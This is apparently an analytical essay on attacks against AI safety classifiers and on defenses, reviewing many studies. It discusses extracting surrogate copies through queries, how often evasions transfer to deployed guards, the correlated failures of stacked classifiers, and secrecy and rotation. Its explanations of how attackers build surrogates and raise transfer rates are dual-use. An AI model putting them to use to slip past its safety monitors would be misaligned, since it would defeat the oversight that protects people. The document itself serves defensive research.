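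A newer kind of defense changes the scores to make them less useful for training a copy. When a classifier has many possible labels, the probabilities of the wrong ones are informative. Suppose a model labels a photo as 70% cat, 25% dog and 5% truck. A copy trained on those numbers learns that cats look more like dogs than like trucks. If the service instead returns 40% cat, 22% dog and 38% truck, the top answer is still correct, but the copy wrongly learns that cats look more like trucks than like dogs.

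ADS-C makes such changes as large as it can while guaranteeing that the top label stays the same. Across three image datasets, copies trained on the altered scores were 13 to 30 percentage points less accurate than copies trained on the original ones, while the protected model's accuracy didn't change. An earlier version of the method, without the guarantee, lowered the model's accuracy by 22 to 33 points to have the same effect on copies.

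But an attacker can ignore the altered scores and train only on the top label, which never changes. Ullah and Khojasteh found that a copy trained this way did just as well as before. ADS-C therefore protects about as well as hiding the scores, while still giving customers some kind of score. Those scores are no longer reliable, though, so anyone who uses them to set a threshold gets worse results.

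The method also seems a poor fit for safety classifiers. The experiments used image classifiers with 10, 100 and 200 classes, but a basic safety classifier has only two, allowed and blocked. The probability of one determines the probability of the other, so there are no relationships among wrong answers to distort. The service could only misstate the classifier's confidence, and if it returns only a verdict, it has no probabilities to alter.

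### Why queries are the scarce input

The deployed classifier's decisions are the only input an attacker can't produce alone, now that computing time and public labels cost almost nothing. Almost anyone could afford the $85 limit on API fees in the study by Yao and colleagues, though it is more than 200 times the 38 cents for a training run. The decisions are scarce because the company controls who gets an account, how many requests each account can make and how much each answer reveals. It can also keep a record of every request.

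Cheap training makes each answer from a deployed classifier more valuable to an attacker. Tramèr and colleagues point out that an attacker who is unsure what kind of model the target uses can collect its answers once and reuse them to train and compare many candidates. When training was expensive, an attacker might have been able to afford only a few. A defender can still make the copy worse by hiding scores or limiting queries, but can't stop the attacker from making full use of the answers already collected.

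An attacker who uses extraction also gives up some of the secrecy that makes a surrogate attractive (A4), because the company can see the queries used to build the copy, even though it can't see the attacker practicing on it afterward. An attacker who trains only on public data avoids this exposure but can't measure the surrogate's fidelity, because that also requires the deployed classifier's decisions.

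## Whether what fools the copy fools the original

Practicing on a surrogate helps an attacker only if the harmful requests that get past it also get past the deployed classifier (premise A3). Measured rates of this transfer range from zero to 100%. The rate seems to depend largely on what the two models have in common and on whether the attacker changes text or images.

### What the transfer rate measures

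The transfer rate is a conditional probability:

transfer rate = P(input evades the deployed classifier | input evades the surrogate)

High fidelity guarantees a high transfer rate only when the surrogate misses a lot. Suppose the two classifiers agree on a share F of some set of harmful requests, and a share e gets past the surrogate. In the worst case, every disagreement is a request that the surrogate allows and the deployed classifier blocks, so

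transfer rate ≥ 1 − (1 − F)/e

If the classifiers agree on 98% of the requests and the surrogate misses 10% of them, at least 80% of those misses also get past the deployed classifier. But if the surrogate misses only 2%, none of them might, because the 2% it misses could be the same 2% on which the classifiers disagree.

Even this minimum applies only to the kind of request used to measure fidelity. An attacker creates new inputs and keeps the ones the surrogate gets wrong, and many of these are unlike anything in either classifier's training data. Training pushes two classifiers toward the same answer where labeled examples exist, but they can differ freely on other inputs.

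A transfer rate can also look higher than it should. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, took ten altered requests that evaded a text classifier and scored them with versions of the same classifier saved at four points in its training. Of the 40 results, 14 were evasions, an apparent transfer rate of 35%. But in 12 of those 14, the version being tested had also missed the original request. In the 28 cases where it had caught the original, the altered request evaded it only twice (7%). Both kinds of evasion are useful to an attacker, but the surrogate contributed nothing to the 12, since the unaltered request would have worked too.

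### Why evasions transfer

The main explanations predate chatbots and come from work on images and simple classifiers. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, considered an attacker who makes a small change of size ε to an input, in the direction that most increases the surrogate's error. The target's error then rises by approximately

ε × g × cos θ

Here g measures how sensitive the target is to small changes in the input, and θ is the angle between the direction that most increases the surrogate's error and the one that most increases the target's. An attacker with full access to the target can make the angle zero, so cos θ = 1. At 60 degrees, a change of the same size raises the target's error half as much, and at 90 degrees it doesn't raise it at all. The formula assumes the attacker can make changes of any size, as with the brightness of a pixel,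 so it is only a rough guide for text, which changes by whole words or tokens.

The surrogate and the target can have similar directions without sharing any training examples. In one experiment, Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to tell handwritten 8s from 9s, using 5,900 images for the target and 5,900 different ones for the surrogate, and never queried the target. Attacks still transferred, and they transferred better from surrogates whose directions were closer to the target's. Simpler surrogates also tended to work better than complex ones of the same type. A complex model's errors depend more on its particular training examples, so an attack may exploit an error that retraining the same model on new data would remove.

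In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) offered a reason why a change that fools one model can also fool another trained separately. They argue that data contain patterns that predict the right label but are so faint that a tiny change can reverse them. People don't notice these patterns, but a classifier trained only for accuracy will use any that help. Two classifiers trained on similar data are likely to learn the same patterns, so a change that reverses one of them fools both.

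To test this, the team slightly altered photos so that a trained classifier put them in the wrong category, then relabeled each photo with that category. To a person, every new label looked wrong. A new classifier trained only on these photos still got 43.7% of ordinary test photos right, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten categories. The faint patterns must therefore carry real information. The team also trained five types of network on data made this way. Attacks on the original classifier most often fooled the types that learned the most from this data.

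This doesn't explain every evasion. Ilyas and colleagues cite Nakkiran, who built attacks that avoid such patterns, and those attacks didn't transfer. The faint patterns also may not be sharply distinct from the ones people recognize. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that the faint ones rely on the same underlying patterns as the sturdier ones.

Text classifiers probably share patterns too. If public training data teach a surrogate and a deployed classifier to react to alarming words, both may miss a harmful request that avoids those words. Gaps in the training data can also cause both to miss the same messages. A classifier that Tan and colleagues trained on public English data did poorly on Singaporean text, and an attacker's surrogate trained on the same data would presumably miss many of the same messages.

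A shared base model is another likely cause. Two guard models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model start with identical internal representations, and fine-tuning may leave much of that structure unchanged. The results on text provide mixed evidence for this.

### Results on text

In the most direct test on safety classifiers, Leong took 50 altered requests that had evaded a small classifier based on DeBERTa and gave them to Llama Guard 3. None evaded it. With 50 attempts, the true transfer rate could still be as high as 7.1%, and Leong tested only one kind of automated attack in this comparison.

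Some of the alterations did affect Llama Guard, in one case lowering its score from about 0.99 to 0.81. That request still counted as blocked because the threshold was 0.5, but a company that had raised its threshold to 0.9 to reduce false refusals would have let it through. The transfer rate therefore depends partly on the threshold the company chooses.

Leong suggests that transfer may have been harder because the two models split text into tokens differently. A sequence of 20 DeBERTa tokens becomes about 35 tokens for Llama Guard, so changing one token in the first model can shift the boundaries of several in the second. This explanation is plausible but untested, and it can't account for the low transfer rate between saved versions of one classifier, which split text identically and share a base model and training data. That rate, 2 of 28, fits better with the idea that the attack exploited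 quirks that appeared and disappeared during training, but the sample is very small and the true rate could be above 20%.

These tests provide little evidence about attackers who simply reword a request. When a language model repeatedly rephrased 30 harmful requests, only one got past Leong's DeBERTa classifier, which is too few to estimate a transfer rate. GPT-4o-mini recognized that one as harmful.

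Attacks on the models that answer questions have sometimes transferred much better. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, tested text attacks on 16 models that accept both text and images. They built each attack against two of the models and tried it on the other 14, using text alone. The same attack could succeed 100% of the time on one new model and never on another. Attacks showed some sign of transferring better between models built on the same language model, while sharing an image component made little or no difference.

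Attacks have also transferred to a complete system. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) reports a 33% attack success rate against layered safeguards the team had no access to, compared with 71% when they had limited access. An attack had to get past every layer to count, so each classifier must have let through at least 33% of the requests. This is the strongest evidence here that A3 can hold well enough to matter, though the team built the safeguards themselves and the result may not apply to a company's private system.

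The attacker may also be able to raise the transfer rate. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) found in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* that transfer between answering models depends on how strongly an attack works on the first model and how similarly the two models represent text. Training the first model on the second one's answers to harmless prompts made attacks transfer better. That is worrying for providers because harmless prompts don't look suspicious. But an attacker learns very little from a classifier's verdicts on harmless prompts, so the same approach should work much less well for copying a classifier.

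### Why low transfer between image guards is weak evidence

The lowest transfer rates across several guard models come from image attacks. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) attacked four guards that check images together with text. The attack images worked 75.6% to 85.9% of the time on the guard they targeted, but only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time on the other three. Transfer was no higher than 3.7% even between two guards that came from the same project and have similar designs.

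Shi and colleagues, though, altered harmless photos so that a guard would block them. Such false alarms could disrupt a service but wouldn't get a harmful request through, and they may be easier or harder to transfer than attacks that hide harmful content. The team also had no reason to make the attack transfer, because in their scenario the attacker might be a rival company that would want its own guard to remain unaffected. They attribute the low transfer rates to the guards' different image encoders, the components that turn a picture into numbers, but didn't isolate that cause.

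Gupta and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect such a result from images and not from text. Suppose a model turns an input x into a list of H numbers, φ(x), and computes its output as

f(x) = w · φ(x)

A second model could rotate that list of numbers and rotate the weights w to match. Its internal numbers would be different, but its output would be the same for every input. Any change to x would change both outputs equally, so an attack on the input would always transfer.

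Now suppose the attacker can change the internal numbers directly. The change that does the most damage in the first model points in a nearly random direction in the second. For a random rotation, the average size of its effect, as a fraction of the effect on the first model, is about

√(2 / (π × H))

With 4,096 internal numbers, a common size for a language model, this is about 1.2%, and the effect is as likely to help the second model as to harm it. Real models aren't random rotations of each other, but in the team's experiments, attacks on internal numbers still mostly failed to transfer between image classifiers and between language models, except when the models' representations were closely aligned.

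Many models that accept images attach an image encoder to an existing language model. The encoder turns a picture into a block of numbers much like the language model's internal ones, so Gupta and colleagues treat an altered image as a change to those internal numbers. An attacker who types text into a chatbot changes the input itself. The low rates that Shi and colleagues measured are therefore roughly what this theory predicts for images, and they don't show that text guards would resist transfer as well.

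The same mathematics limits how much a defender gains by hiding a classifier's internals. If a probe on a private model made the same decisions as a public text classifier, every text that evaded one would evade the other. Using private activations makes attacks transfer less only if it leads the probe to make different mistakes from the public classifier.

### Better surrogates from robust training

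An attacker's best surrogate may be a model trained to resist attacks. In adversarial training, developers train a model on inputs altered to fool it, which usually makes it more robust. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) compared image classifiers with and without this training, both as surrogates and as targets. The table gives the targets' average accuracy on attacks built against the surrogates, so a lower number means more attacks transferred.

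| Surrogate | Accuracy of robust targets | Accuracy of standard targets |
|---|---|---|
| Robust | 13.2% | 26.6% |
| Standard | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Robust surrogates produced stronger attacks on both kinds of target, and against robust targets the choice of surrogate made a difference of 35 percentage points. The comparison is fair within each column but less so across a row, because the robust models classify only about 60% to 69% of unaltered images correctly, which lowers their scores before any attack.

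Awad and colleagues think robust models rely more on the parts of an object that a person would notice, such as an animal's head and legs, and less on fine texture. Different models share these larger patterns, so an attack that disrupts the patterns works on many models. Attacks built on standard models transferred well mainly between closely related models, such as small and large versions of the same design. Demontis and colleagues' finding about simpler surrogates also suggests that an attacker may do better with a model that has learned the common patterns than with one that also reproduces the target's quirks.

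If this were also true of text, a company that published a carefully hardened guard model would give attackers a better tool against everyone else's guards. The image results can't establish that. An attacker can slightly alter every pixel of a photo without changing what it shows, but changing a few words can change the meaning of a request, so the rates measured on images don't carry over to text. The general idea that shared patterns transfer and quirks don't is more likely to hold for text, but it still needs testing on safety classifiers.

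### What a defender can change

To lower the transfer rate, a defender has to make the classifier's mistakes different from those of any surrogate an attacker is likely to build. Changing only the architecture may not be enough, since attacks in the image studies often transferred between different types of network. For text, changing the base model seems more promising, given the DeBERTa and Llama Guard result, but an attacker can cheaply try several public base models.

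Private training data could help keep attacks from transferring if the data differ in kind from the attacker's. Secrecy alone helps less, because in the handwriting experiment, attacks transferred between models trained on separate images from the same collection. A company that collects another 30,000 ordinary jailbreak prompts may end up with much the same classifier as the attacker. Examples labeled by biologists, or attacks that only the company has seen, are more likely to change which requests the classifier misses.

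A defender can also train directly against transfer. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) used LoRA to fine-tune five chat models so that each represented harmful prompts differently from a second model, called the anchor. Training used 30 harmful prompts and several hundred harmless ones, and took 15 to 30 minutes on one GPU. Of 2,000 attacks built against 20 models, at most 1.1% succeeded on any of the five defended models. The largest improvement was on Mistral, where 36% had succeeded before the training.

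The different representations may not have caused the improvement. When the team trained Mistral without the part of the method that pushes it away from the anchor, transferred attacks still failed every time, so the other parts of the training, which encourage refusals, were apparently enough. Pushing the models apart does seem to have made the defense more usable. Refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful rose by 4.1 percentage points with that part of the method and by 32.4 without it. Similarity between models also didn't consistently predict transfer. Within families of related models, more similar pairs had higher transfer rates (a correlation of 0.91), but between families the relationship reversed (−0.34).

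The defense was weaker when attackers worked directly on the defended model. One attack that reframes a request's meaning succeeded 50% of the time on Llama 3 before the defensive training and 42% of the time after it. Wertheizer and colleagues didn't test attacks built against the defended model and its anchor together.

AnchorRep protects the model that answers, and a classifier would need different training. Pushing its internal representations away from a public model's would not be enough, because two classifiers can have completely different representations and still make the same decisions. The training would have to change which harmful requests the classifier misses without making it block more harmless ones. In the five chat models, the change in refusals of harmless but alarming prompts ranged from a 7.7-point fall to a 6.2-point rise.

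## Whether several cheap classifiers protect better than one

A defender who can train a safety classifier for less than a dollar can easily train ten. Running all ten on every request protects better than running one only if they miss different attacks, and each added classifier can also block harmless requests that the others would have allowed.

### The chance that an attack passes two classifiers

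Let B₁ equal 1 if a harmful request gets past the first classifier and 0 if it doesn't, and define B₂ the same way for the second. The request gets past both only if B₁ × B₂ = 1. If the miss rates are p₁ and p₂, the average of that product over all harmful requests is

P(passes both) = p₁p₂ + Cov(B₁, B₂)

The covariance is positive when the two classifiers miss the same requests more often than chance would predict. Dividing it by the two standard deviations gives the correlation ρ, which can't go above 1 or below −1. A quantity that is always 0 or 1 has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), so

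P(passes both) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

A miss rate of about 10% is realistic. The benchmark *TRACE* (2026) compared 18 guard models, and one of the more balanced ones missed 9.58% of harmful prompts and wrongly flagged 9.11% of harmless ones. If two classifiers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent (ρ = 0), 1% of attacks get past both. If the correlation is 0.6, 6.4% get past both (0.01 + 0.6 × 0.09). If it is 1, 10% do, because the second classifier catches nothing that the first misses.

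In the middle case, 64% of the requests in this set that pass the first classifier also pass the second. This share is the transfer rate.

Even with a correlation of 0.6, the second classifier stops about a third of the attacks that the first one misses. But the formula applies to a fixed set of requests, and an adaptive attacker will look for requests that both classifiers miss.

### The price in false refusals

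Suppose a defender runs ten filters and blocks a request if any of them flags it. If each filter refuses 0.5% of harmless requests and their mistakes are independent, together they refuse

1 − 0.995¹⁰ = 4.9%

That is almost 100 times the share of traffic that Anthropic's 2026 system flags. If all ten filters refused the same harmless requests, the total would stay at 0.5%. The ideal classifiers would therefore miss different attacks but have the same false alarms. This is probably hard to achieve, because a classifier that detects attacks in an unusual way is likely to have unusual false alarms too.

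A defender with ten classifiers can keep the total false refusal rate at 0.5% by raising the thresholds until each classifier refuses only about 0.05% of harmless requests, but then each one misses more attacks. To judge fairly whether ten classifiers are better than one, a tester has to set both systems to the same overall false refusal rate.

The rule for combining verdicts also matters. The table shows three classifiers that each miss 10% of attacks and refuse 0.5% of harmless requests, assuming their mistakes are independent.

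| Rule | Attacks missed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| One classifier alone | 10% | 0.5% |
| Block if any of the three flags | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Block if at least two flag | 2.8% | 0.0075% |
| Block only if all three flag | 27.1% | almost none |

A majority vote does better than a single classifier in both columns. Both improvements shrink when the classifiers tend to make the same mistakes, and three identical classifiers give the same results as one classifier (the first row) under any voting rule.

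### Seven safeguards in one stack

Companies often layer safeguards on the assumption that they fail on different inputs. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested this assumption on seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open chat model. The safeguards were an 8-billion-parameter guard model, two probes reading different layers of Vicuna, two filters that look for unnatural text, an added instruction that encourages Vicuna to refuse, and a method that sends Vicuna several altered copies of a prompt and follows the majority of its responses. An automated attacker that knew the defense tried to get answers to 100 harmful requests, and the team repeated each attack three times.

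They separated three quantities that are easy to confuse:

- *Shared vulnerable requests*: whether the same harmful requests succeed against two safeguards when the attacker writes a new prompt for each.
- *Shared prompt failures*: whether two safeguards miss the same prompt, which is what the formula for ρ describes.
- *Stack failures*: how often an attacker succeeds against all the safeguards working together.

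Leaving out pairs with the guard model, the safeguards tended to fail on the same requests, with correlations between pairs ranging from 0.49 to 0.65. Most of this overlap came from the requests themselves, since Vicuna answers some much more readily than others, so it is weak evidence that the safeguards share weaknesses. Adjusting for this difference between requests removed 71% of the correlation. When the same attack was run three times on Vicuna with no safeguards, the average correlation between runs was 0.62. No pair of safeguards exceeded this by more than 0.026, which is far too small a difference to measure with 100 requests.

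Without that control, a reader could easily blame the safeguards for a pattern that appears even without them. But the safeguards still aren't independent, so a defender who multiplies their separate failure rates will overestimate how much protection they provide together.

To measure shared prompt failures, Alotaibi and Ahmed gave the same 800 attack prompts to every safeguard. One text filter and one probe had a correlation of exactly 1, but only because neither blocked any prompts. Two other safeguards blocked 7 and 30 prompts, and the guard model blocked 786. A high correlation can therefore mean either that two classifiers share a flaw or that neither has any effect, and a tester needs the results without safeguards to tell which.

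The next table covers failures of classifier stacks. The predicted rate is the share of requests that succeeded against every classifier in the stack when the team attacked each one separately.

| Stack | Predicted attack success | Measured attack success | Best member alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven safeguards | 2% | 2% | 3% |
| Six, without the guard model | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| The two probes | 67% | 75% | 73% |
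| The two text filters | 65% | 72% | 72% |

The test detected no advantage for the full stack over the guard model, since the gap between 2% and 3% comes from two attempts out of 300. The six weaker safeguards together beat the best of them, but by less than half the margin expected from testing each one separately. Adding one probe to the other gave no measurable benefit.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions among the safeguards, but interactions can't explain all of it. The two text filters blocked almost none of the 800 prompts, so they had little opportunity to interact, yet the prediction for the pair was still seven points too low. Much of this error probably arose because automated attacks sometimes fail by chance. The prediction counts a request as safe if either of two separate attacks failed, whereas an attacker facing both filters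 at once needs only one successful attempt. Whatever the cause, testing the safeguards separately made the combination look stronger than it was.

Stacking also caused many false refusals. Vicuna alone refused 8% of 100 harmless prompts written to resemble the harmful ones, and with the guard model it refused 26%. Sixty percent of the prompts were refused by at least one of the seven setups, but the stack refused 83%, including 23 prompts that no safeguard had refused when tested alone. On another collection of harmless but alarming prompts, the stack refused 398 of 400.

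Ordinary traffic would be refused less often, because few real questions look so suspicious. The extra 23 refusals also came from an unusual kind of stack, in which two of the defenses change Vicuna's input or how the system chooses an answer. Those changes can cause new refusals and alter the activations the probes measure. Classifiers that only check text and block it don't affect one another, so a stack of them refuses only what at least one would refuse alone.

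The guard model provided nearly all the protection against the first attack, but its miss rate rose from 3% to 19% under a second kind of automated attack, even though the attacker tried only about a thirtieth as many prompts. The other six safeguards let through less than before, as expected with fewer attempts. A defender who had kept only the guard model because of the first test would have relied on a result specific to that attack. The study reports results for the second attack only against individual safeguards, so it doesn't show whether the full stack would have protected better.

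The study's two models, Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, are from 2023 and far weaker than current systems. Llama-2 refused so readily that the attack succeeded on only about 15% of requests even without safeguards, which made most of the comparisons too imprecise to use. On Llama-2, the stack without the guard model again did worse than predicted, letting through 6% of attacks instead of the predicted 1%.

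Better classifiers make this kind of measurement harder because joint failures become too rare to study. Butler and Finelli made the same point about software whose failure could kill people in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two classifiers each miss one attack in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both should miss the same attack about once in a million. A tester would need several million attacks to check that rate, and those attacks would have to resemble the ones a real attacker will use.

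### A probe combined with a larger classifier

Anthropic's 2026 system gives better evidence for combining classifiers, partly because its two components read different things. Cunningham and colleagues first built a cascade of two external classifiers, which read the text of the conversation. The average cost of a cascade is

cost = c₁ + f × c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of running the two stages and f is the share of traffic that reaches the second. In this version, the first stage cost about a third as much as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The total was therefore 0.33 + 0.10, or 43% of the cost of running the larger classifier on everything, and the first stage accounted for 77% of it.

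The team then replaced the first stage with a probe, which takes almost no compute to run. With 5.5% of traffic reaching the second stage, total compute fell to about 5.5% of what the larger classifier would need to check all traffic, or an eighth of what the earlier cascade used.

In a cascade, the first-stage probe sends the requests it flags to a larger classifier instead of blocking them, so a false alarm uses extra computing time but doesn't by itself cause a refusal. The probe's threshold for flagging can therefore be very low, and it flags about 110 times as much traffic as the system finally refuses. But an attack the probe misses never reaches the larger classifier, so improving that classifier wouldn't catch it.

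For the traffic that does reach the second stage, the system combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system blocks anything that scores above 0, and an attack lowers the classifier's score to −1 while the probe's score stays at 2. The final score is (0.55 × 2) + (0.45 × −1) = 0.65, so the system blocks the attack. To get through, the attacker has to lower both scores or lower one of them a great deal.

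Averaging helps most when the two scores contain different errors. If each score has an error with variance σ² and the errors have a correlation of r, the error in their plain average has variance

σ²(1 + r) / 2

Independent errors cut the variance in half, while identical errors leave it unchanged.

The team compared scores on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break earlier systems. The probe's scores correlated less with an external classifier's scores than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with the external classifier stopped more attacks than either did alone. It also stopped more than two external classifiers did together, while using less compute. The team chose the weights for each combination on the same data it used for testing, which inflates the results, but equal weights worked almost as well.

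The classifiers were all trained on the same kind of data, so the data can't easily explain the difference. A more likely reason is that both external classifiers have to interpret the text independently, while the probe uses the protected model's own interpretation. If an attacker disguises a request so well that a small classifier doesn't recognize it, the protected model still has to interpret the request correctly to answer it, and its activations may show what the request means.

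The probes in the Vicuna study performed far worse. One blocked 89% of plain harmful prompts but none of the 300 that the attacker had adapted to it. That attacker could check every prompt against the probe, which outsiders can't do with a company's private model. The 7,000 exchanges also came from people attacking other classifiers, so they don't show how well the new probe would work against someone trying to evade it. The team tested evasion by paying people to attack the complete systems.

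| System | Relative computing cost | Serious weaknesses found | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two external classifiers | 28 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

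Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one serious weakness, which took 30 hours to find, and no jailbreak that got detailed answers to all eight test questions. The system clearly saves a lot of computation, but it is much less certain that it improves security. At the earlier cascade's rate, testers would have found about 1.7 serious weaknesses in 198,000 queries, so finding one is no evidence that the final system is stronger.

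Testers in the bounty program found no jailbreak that answered all eight questions in either the earlier cascade or the final system. But experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for the earlier cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools. The testers' result on the final system is therefore weaker evidence of its security than 1,736 hours of work would suggest.

### Why cheap classifiers miss the same attacks

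Engineers tried a similar idea with ordinary software decades ago. If several people write the same program separately, a majority vote among the programs should correct each person's mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, then ran a million random tests on each program.

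Of the 27 programs, 23 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the tests, including six that never failed. But far more tests than expected made several programs fail at once, in some cases eight. Although the students had worked alone, they named very similar parts of the problem as the most difficult.

Eckhardt and Lee had already given a theoretical explanation, which Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies to AI systems that check each other's work. Some inputs are hard for everyone, so even people or models that work separately tend to fail on them together. Suppose 90% of attacks are easy to detect and two classifiers each miss 2% of those, while the other 10% are hard and each classifier misses 82% of those. Each misses 10% overall. If their mistakes are independent within each group, the share of attacks that passes both is

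0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 6.8%

That corresponds to a correlation of 0.64, even though neither classifier influenced the other. Retraining a classifier on another sample of the same data may change which easy attacks it misses, but does little to help it catch the hard ones.

Cheap classifiers also tend to be related, because developers save money by starting from the same few families of free pretrained models. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) used four public guard models for comparison, of which two came from Llama, one from Mistral and one from Gemma. A defender who combines the two Llama guards is running two related models. The low transfer between DeBERTa and Llama Guard in Leong's test suggests that using different base models can help, but it doesn't remove every shared weakness. In *TRACE*, one type of disguised prompt reduced the F1 scores of two leading guard models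 to 35% and 30% when they judged the final answers.

Cheap labels can also lead classifiers to make the same mistakes. Many developers have a large language model label their training examples, as Zaratiana and colleagues did with part of their data. If ten classifiers learn from the same model's labels, they can all learn its errors, and a vote among them won't correct an error that most of them share.

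*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) measured a related effect in models that answer questions. It estimated how many different attacks are needed to break every model in a group, a number that is lower when the models share weaknesses. The table shows the results of fine-tuning each group on the outputs of one teacher model and then on those of another.

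| Group | Before fine-tuning | After training on DeepSeek-R1's outputs | After more training on Claude Opus 4.6's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models from five developers | 5.41 attacks | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Six models, five of them Qwen | 3.26 attacks | 3.07 | 1.73 |

Part of the decline could come from each model becoming easier to attack, since fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. But in a group of ten small models, the average model's resistance to attack fell by only 5%, while the number of attacks needed to break 85% of the group fell by 15%, so the models also seem to share more weaknesses than before. Safety classifiers serve a different purpose, but they are often trained on other models' outputs in much the same way.

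Better base models may not solve the problem. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found that language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. They had to adjust for accuracy, because two very accurate models will usually agree even if their mistakes are unrelated. For a choice between two labels, a simple form of this adjustment is

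k = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate will agree on 82% of requests if their errors are independent, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. If they agree on 92.8%, then k, the share of the possible agreement beyond chance, is 0.6. A defender who sees only the 92.8% can't tell how much of it comes from both classifiers being accurate.

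Buying from different companies doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models to find which kinds of difference predict fewer shared errors. They measured how much two models' answers differed in meaning and in character sequences. For the character sequences, they compressed the answers together. If the combined file is hardly larger than the compressed file for one answer, the two share many patterns.

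Models whose answers had fewer patterns in common made fewer of the same mistakes on exam-style questions. The association was modest (−0.216, on a scale where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship), but it had the same direction on all ten tests. Differences in meaning didn't predict fewer shared mistakes. Even the pairs that differed most in their patterns shared more errors than expected by chance. None of the tests measured how well models detect attacks, so the result is more useful as a warning against trusting brand names than as a method for choosing classifiers.

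Correlated failures reduce the value of extra classifiers without eliminating it. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment using 48 programs written by AI agents. On 429 of the one million tests, at least two programs failed, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. A majority vote among three programs still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ghanem describes another study, by Nogueira and colleagues, in which a vote among five programs gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

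Those experiments used fixed or random tests, which only occasionally hit a weakness that most of the classifiers share. An attacker who finds such a weakness can use it every time.

### Which differences are worth paying for

A second classifier is most likely to help if it has information the first one lacks, such as the model's answer to the prompt. *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) examined 41,944 pairs of prompts and answers from seven open models and found that at least 93% of the answers to malicious prompts were safe, often because the model had refused. The best guard models that read the answer scored 0.885 on a scale that summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds, where 1 is perfect, while those that read only the prompt scored between 0.05 and 0.51.

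Some of that gap is unavoidable, because the study's labels described the whole interaction, and a prompt can't show whether a model will comply. That is a good reason to spend money first on a classifier that reads the model's answer, and only then on a second one for prompts. Private activations, as in Anthropic's system, and expert labels can also supply information that the first classifier lacks.

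There is much less reason to expect different mistakes from classifiers that differ only in company name, random seed or sample of the same public data. An attacker can also train several such classifiers on that data and practice against all of them.

The defender can measure what a candidate adds. If the current classifier misses a share p₁ of attacks, adding another reduces the misses by

p₁ × (1 − share of those misses that the new classifier also misses)

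Suppose the current classifier misses 10% of attacks. One candidate misses only 8% overall but 70% of the attacks the current classifier misses, so adding it stops another 3% of attacks. A second candidate misses 30% overall but only 40% of the attacks the current classifier misses, so adding it stops another 6%. The second candidate is the more useful addition even though it performs worse alone, provided it doesn't refuse too many harmless requests.

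The defender should also compare both candidates with lowering the current classifier's threshold. If the lower threshold catches as many extra attacks for the same increase in false refusals, a second classifier isn't worth running.

Cheap training lets defenders search for good combinations. A defender who trains 50 classifiers for about $20 can score all 1,225 possible pairs on the same attacks. With so many pairs, the best result will be partly luck, so the defender needs to check it against fresh attacks. People then have to attack the chosen combination as a whole, because Alotaibi and Ahmed found that attackers got past the assembled stack more often than tests of its parts had predicted in every comparison precise enough to show a difference.

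## Whether secrecy, rotation and randomization help

A defender with ten classifiers can also run one at a time and keep attackers from knowing which. Each request then takes only one classifier's computing time, and the false refusal rate stays at the average of the ten instead of adding up. If premise D3 is right, what an attacker has learned about one classifier goes out of date.

A company can also rely on secrecy alone by running one classifier and hiding how it works. Rotation and randomization change the classifier an attacker faces, but only randomization can give different verdicts on the same request sent twice in a row.

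### Whether a classifier can serve as a key

In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Many people build and use a cipher, so its design is hard to hide, and replacing it after a leak is slow. Kerckhoffs's principle, long a rule in cryptography, is to rely instead on the secrecy of the key, because it is short and its owners can change it in minutes.

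A training run for a safety classifier costs 38 cents, so a company could publish its method and keep only the classifier it is running secret, replacing it as it would a cryptographic key. This would protect less than changing a key does, because an old key is useless once it has been replaced. A 128-bit key has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a guess that is wrong by a single bit decrypts nothing. Classifiers trained on similar data share mistakes, so some inputs that fool a surrogate classifier built by an attacker will also fool the company's. A new classifier also needs testing, which a new key does not.

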